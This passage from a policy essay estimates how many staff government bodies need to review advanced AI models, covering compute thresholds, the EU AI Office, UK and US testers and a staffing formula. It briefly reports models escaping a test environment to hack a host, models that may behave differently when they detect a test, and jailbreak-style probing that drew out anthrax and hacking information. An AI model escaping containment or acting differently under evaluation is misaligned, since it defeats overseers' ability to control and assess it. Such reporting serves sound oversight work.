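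The VA's compliance officers audit every consent document each year and each protocol every three years. In 2024 they checked 71,724 documents and found 84 with consent missing or unsigned, about one in 850. At three minutes a document, that would be about 43 hours for each problem found. Tsan thinks every institution should run yearly audits, and told Kusterbeck that "most people don't conduct audits and assume that everything is fine". The argument is persuasive for signature checks, which are quick because they involve so little judgment. To find out whether the board had overlooked a hazard, an auditor would have to review the science again, which takes about as much work as the first review and may repeat its mistakes.

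### Limits on submissions

The last way to reduce the load is to limit how many proposals each person can submit. NIH limits grant applications in much this way, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a limit of five papers per author for 2027. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names and requires a video of an author explaining the work.

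The cap has not kept the total down. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. There might have been more without the new rules, but a limit of five restrains only the most prolific authors. It can't stop a rise that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each. The video may do more, since it takes time to make and is hard to fake for someone who doesn't understand the paper. In that respect it resembles the fee that Takáts proposed for banks' reports. Honest authors also have to spend time making it, and reviewers have to watch it.

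Limiting submissions per researcher is riskier for a safety committee than for a conference. A committee that turned away a researcher's sixth proposal would delay an experiment without having looked at it, and the sixth proposal is no less likely than the first to be dangerous. Researchers might respond by adding the new experiment to an old protocol as an amendment, which tends to get less scrutiny, or by deciding that it doesn't need approval. A safer idea to borrow from STOC would be to ask researchers for a short explanation of the main hazard in their own words. This would discourage careless submissions, and a reviewer could learn something if a researcher struggled to answer.

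## Staffing bodies that review AI systems

The number of people a government needs to review advanced AI models depends mostly on which models must be reviewed and how closely each one is examined. It also depends on what counts as a review. A developer may only have to file a document, may let outsiders test the model, or may have to wait for approval before releasing it. Ethics boards have the power to approve research, but no public body in the European Union, Britain or the United States formally has that power over general-purpose AI models.

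### Who reviews advanced models in December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. The law presumes that models above it pose "systemic risks". The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists the four that the European Commission has named: help with biological attacks, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control of the model.

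The Commission's AI Office is the only authority that enforces these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order changes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the office can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Chinese-language article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) adds that the office can order a developer to take a model off the market. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

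The office has less power over models before release. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case because it generally exempts testing before release.

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit. A Commission vice-president gave these figures in an answer to the European Parliament, quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people.

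Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release and does its own research on making AI safer. It has no regulatory power, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. When it finds a problem, it tells the developer, who decides what to do.

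The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). It works through voluntary agreements and leads unclassified tests of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

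A second American track began with an executive order in June 2026. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of how well models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

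*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalized the details in August but did not publish them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which would be a fair description if developers feel unable to decline.

Three states rely mainly on filings from developers. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar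 on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Reviewer | Trigger | What the developer faces | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Training above 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties | Filing, and testing or orders to make changes if the office chooses | About 40 in the safety unit |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer agrees to give access | Testing | More than 100 technical staff |
| CAISI | The developer signs an agreement, or the model is openly available | Testing | Small teams |
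| US security agencies | A classified level of hacking ability | Voluntary testing for up to 30 days | Unclear |
| California, New York and Illinois | The size of the developer | Filing, plus audits in Illinois from 2028 | Unclear |

A system that only requires filing documents needs the fewest reviewers, but officials can easily accept a document without checking it. The US Department of Health and Human Services once accepted one this way from an ethics board whose president was a dog.

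### How many models cross a threshold

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is already hard to determine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably passed that threshold by about mid-2025, and 22 more that might have. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, because many developers don't say how much computation they use. It had to infer some of the others from test scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

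Developers know their own figures, so a rule that makes them report doesn't depend on such guesses. But a regulator checking the reports would have to rely on those guesses or inspect the company's records. One model on the list, Inflection-2, is at exactly 10²⁵ according to its developer, so an error of a few percent could determine whether it was covered.

The number of models above the threshold will grow quickly if the threshold stays the same. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, under three scenarios. In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative one, investment levels off after the computing clusters already under construction are finished. In the aggressive one, investors pay for a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

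| Scenario | Total above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | Total above 10²⁶ by 2030 | Models in 2030 within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

The last column shows how many models a year a moving threshold would catch if it covered only those trained with more than a tenth of the computation used for the largest model. The other columns are running totals, so they need converting to yearly figures before they can be compared with it. In the median scenario, about 205 models cross the fixed threshold between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030, or 68 a year, while the moving threshold would catch about 11 a year.

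These forecasts date from May 2025 and probably understate a regulator's caseload. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. It thinks the true total could be four times its projection for thresholds far below the frontier. It also counts all versions built from one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, count as one. A law that treated each version separately would cover many more models.

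As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold comes to cover models of a kind that was remarkable when the law passed but has since become common. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions similarly covered more and more ordinary customers as prices rose. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

Raising the threshold as the largest models grow is justified only for some risks. If the concern is that nobody understands the newest systems, a rising threshold makes sense, because people gain experience with older ones. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as dangerous after a rival had trained a larger one. Developers also find ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model below the new threshold can be more capable than earlier models that were above the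 old one. The threshold also depends on the size of the largest training run, which a company may keep secret.

The US order avoids these problems by setting its threshold on measured ability, but someone has to test a model to know whether the rule covers it, much as institutions must evaluate every project under the July 2026 policy on pathogen research. Because the threshold is classified, a developer can't confidently rule out even its weaker models.

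### A formula for the number of staff

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because it wasn't possible to know exactly what the center would need, FedScoop reports. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million, while The Star reports about $10 million for 2026. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing.

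A rough estimate of the need takes one line:

staff = total review hours / usable hours per person

Total review hours are the number of reviews of each kind multiplied by the hours each takes, added together. Usable hours are what remains of a working year after meetings, training, research and other work. The example below uses invented inputs: 1,125 usable hours (five eighths of an 1,800-hour year), 20 hours for a quick screening and 1,500 hours for a full review.

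| Yearly caseload | Total hours | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 screenings and 8 full reviews | 12,800 | About 11 |
| 200 screenings and 8 full reviews | 16,000 | About 14 |
| 200 full reviews | 300,000 | About 267 |

Screening five times as many models requires only three more people. Fully reviewing all 200 models takes about 19 times as many staff as screening them all and fully reviewing eight. Staffing needs therefore depend much more on how many models get a full review than on how many fall under the rule.

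However, the second row is optimistic because it includes no full reviews for the 160 extra models. If the screeners wrongly flagged 5% of them, eight more models would need a full review, and the body would need about 25 people instead of 14. The false alarms would then require almost four times as many additional staff as the added screenings did.

Deadlines raise the number of staff needed further. One person has about 94 usable hours in an average month, so a 1,500-hour review that must finish within a month needs 16 people, compared with the 11 in the first row. If three developers submitted models in the same month, the body would need 48. Staff could temporarily spend their research and meeting hours on reviews, which would reduce the number needed for one model to ten. The body could not let a queue form, because a developer may release its model after the 30 days are over, so a busy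 month would shorten the reviews.

A body that hires enough staff for its busiest month will have more than it needs in other months. Staff at the AI Security Institute do research as well as testing, so they have other work when there is less to test.

### Replacing the invented hours

Nobody seems to publish how many working hours a review of an AI model takes, but a few elapsed times are available. The Star reports that a team at the institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If four people worked on it throughout, that was 24 working hours, close to the invented figure for a screening. The test covered only one kind of misuse, and a proper screening would look at several.

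The institute published its full review of Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Ten people working ten hours a day would have put in 600 hours in that time, though the real total could be much higher because the institute may have had the model earlier. As an upper estimate, the same number of people working eight hours a day through the American window, a month with 21 working days, would put in 1,680 hours.

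| | Invented inputs | Based on six days | Based on 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per screening | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Hours per full review | 1,500 | 600 | 1,680 |
| Staff for 40 screenings and 8 full reviews | 11 | 5 | 13 |
| Staff for 200 screenings and 8 full reviews | 14 | 9 | 16 |
| Staff for 200 full reviews | 267 | 107 | 299 |

The team size is still a guess, so these columns are only somewhat better than the first. But the pattern holds in all three columns. Even by the lowest estimate, fully reviewing 200 models would take more people than the EU's safety unit has, and about as many as the British institute's whole technical staff.

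By the same formula, 40 people with 1,125 usable hours each could do 30 full reviews a year, at 1,500 hours per review, if they did nothing else. The EU's unit could therefore handle the 11 models a year that a moving threshold would catch in 2030 (about 15 people's work), but not the 68 a year above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ (about 91 people's work). The EU's actual threshold is ten times lower, so it would catch even more. However, the Act does not require the office to test every model above that threshold, so the unit can choose among them.

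The unit must also read documents, follow up incidents and prepare cases that could end in large fines. According to Gao, it can receive complaints from members of the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model. The Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act would also have moved oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models to the AI Office, according to a Council of the EU document. Staff who handle complaints about chatbots have less time to test models for bioweapons knowledge.

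Five members of the European Parliament warned the European Commission in May 2026 that the EU AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. On the invented figures, 160 people could complete 120 full reviews a year. That staffing looks generous if the threshold moves and about right if it is fixed, after allowing for time spent on complaints and enforcement.

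Review bodies also have to pay for computing, which the staffing formula leaves out. The AI Security Institute warned in July that tests with a small computing budget may understate how well a model can hack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A body with enough experts but too little computing could finish every review on time and still underestimate what the systems it tested can do.

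### A very broad trigger: "precursor" traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further than any of the rules above. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

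Sanders calls AI a "national emergency". Anyone who believes that has a good argument for including precursors in a ban. A ban on finished superintelligence alone might come too late, because nobody could be sure of switching such a system off. Regulators would also have to recognize it first, which is harder than checking for a trait that appears earlier.

Reason objects that the bill would cover AI already in use. If that is right, the traits would not distinguish dangerous systems from others, just as "engineered genetic material" does not for a biosafety committee. The new department would have to examine nearly every serious model to decide whether it was legal. A wrong decision would also do much more harm than in a review. A false alarm at CAISI means some extra testing, but under a ban the developer would lose the product and would presumably fight the decision with better-paid experts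 than the department's.

The proposed pause would instead lower the caseload, since fewer new models would arrive. But the department would still have to check that nobody was training one, and it would start with all the existing systems at once, much as biosafety committees would under NIH's draft policy. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. AI already helps write so much software that someone would have to decide how much help counts.

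### Where the comparison with research committees breaks down

A university's ethics board may hear from hundreds of researchers a year. By contrast, the 33 AI models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. With so few companies, reviewers can get to know each one well and follow up on last year's problem when the next model arrives. But they also have fewer other places to work if they fall out with one.

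The prevalence effect is hardly a worry with the most advanced models at present. The AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so its reviewers have good reason to expect them. Their difficulty is deciding how serious a gap is when every model has one. A broad trigger for review could bring the prevalence effect back, because a body that screened 200 models would see many that could do little harm.

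A committee member can read a whole protocol, but testers can learn what a model does only by trying things, and they may stop just before the prompt that would have drawn out a dangerous answer. One group at the institute used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts before it gave a recipe for anthrax. The institute is also studying whether some models, unlike research protocols, behave differently when they detect a test.

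AI developers also update their models often, which adds to reviewers' work as amendments do at an ethics board. If each of eight major models had six updates a year and each update took 100 hours to check, the work would need another four people. Skipping these checks would be risky, because further training on the same base model can change what a model can do, as it did when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1.

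Money alone won't get AI review bodies the experts they need. Staff below senior leadership at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. CAISI requires US citizenship and in-person work, according to NIST, which shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted some excellent researchers but had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. A university can usually ask another professor to join its biosafety committee, but an AI review body that needs 50 more specialists may have to hire them from the companies whose models they will test, which creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining.

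The biggest difference is that the reviewers need the developers' cooperation. An ethics board that wants a missing document can refuse to approve the study until it gets one. The British institute has no such power, and developers don't tell it how they trained their models. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing when Anthropic announced the model. The AI Office struggled to get access, according to The Next Web, although the office's new powers make access mandatory where necessary. Testers who depend on a developer's invitation have some reason to hold back public criticism. There is little evidence that this has softened any findings, but such softening would be hard to detect.

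Governments can also limit their own testers. Budd wrote to the White House after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. Publication matters more for these testers than for an ethics board, because a tester that can't block a release can still warn the model's potential users by publishing what it finds.

Outside auditors could help, but the case of Coast, the commercial ethics board that approved a fake gel, suggests that how they are paid matters. If developers choose and pay the auditors that Illinois will require, the quick and lenient ones may get the most business. For the classified American tests, the Federation of American Scientists has a better idea, which is to use federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory that don't depend on developers' fees. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which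 models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

Part of the comparison does hold up well, because AI reviewers, like committee members, have limited time and rely on the people they review for much of what they know. The European Parliament's lead member on AI complained that Europe learned of the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog". The Johns Hopkins ethics board similarly relied on the researchers it was reviewing for information about hexamethonium.

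### Broad triggers or narrow ones

The best argument for a broad trigger is that nobody knows in advance which models are dangerous. Training computation is a reasonable guide to general ability but a poor one to particular hazards. A small model trained on the wrong biological data might be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. A mistake may also be permanent, because once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and an order to withdraw it achieves little. Models released this way can be very capable. The Next Web reports that developers ranked Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, above the leading American ones on a blind coding test. Screening every model under a broad trigger would mean 160 extra screenings and three extra staff, which seems a modest addition.

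Quick screening saves reviewers time only if it works, and the institute's warning about small budgets suggests that quick tests may be the least reliable. Under the break-even rule for triage, a sorting step that misses many dangerous models can do worse than a brief review of every model. A cursory test that finds nothing may even do harm if the developer then tells customers that the government examined the model.

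Supporters of narrow triggers can also point out that full reviews compete for the same few experts. Someone who knows how to test whether a model could help people make nerve agents should not spend months reviewing translation software. A broad rule would also burden smaller developers more. A large company can assign a team to deal with regulators, but a university group might give up on releasing its model, as some social scientists surely gave up on surveys.

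These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different levels of review. A broad filing rule takes the state little work and gives it a list of who is building what. The state doesn't have enough staff to test every model on that list, so testing needs a narrower trigger, and measured ability is a better basis for one than computation or revenue. Complaints can bring in models that fall below that threshold. The EU's whistleblower channel is useful for this, since an employee may know about a dangerous result that no form covers. Complaints also burden staff, because their number is unpredictable and most will probably lead to no action, as with banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

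A body that screens widely should also give a few unflagged models a full review to see what the screening misses. Four such reviews a year would take about five people on the invented figures, a large share of a small team, and would reveal only gross failures in the screening. If a tenth of the unflagged models were dangerous, a random four would include at least one about a third of the time.
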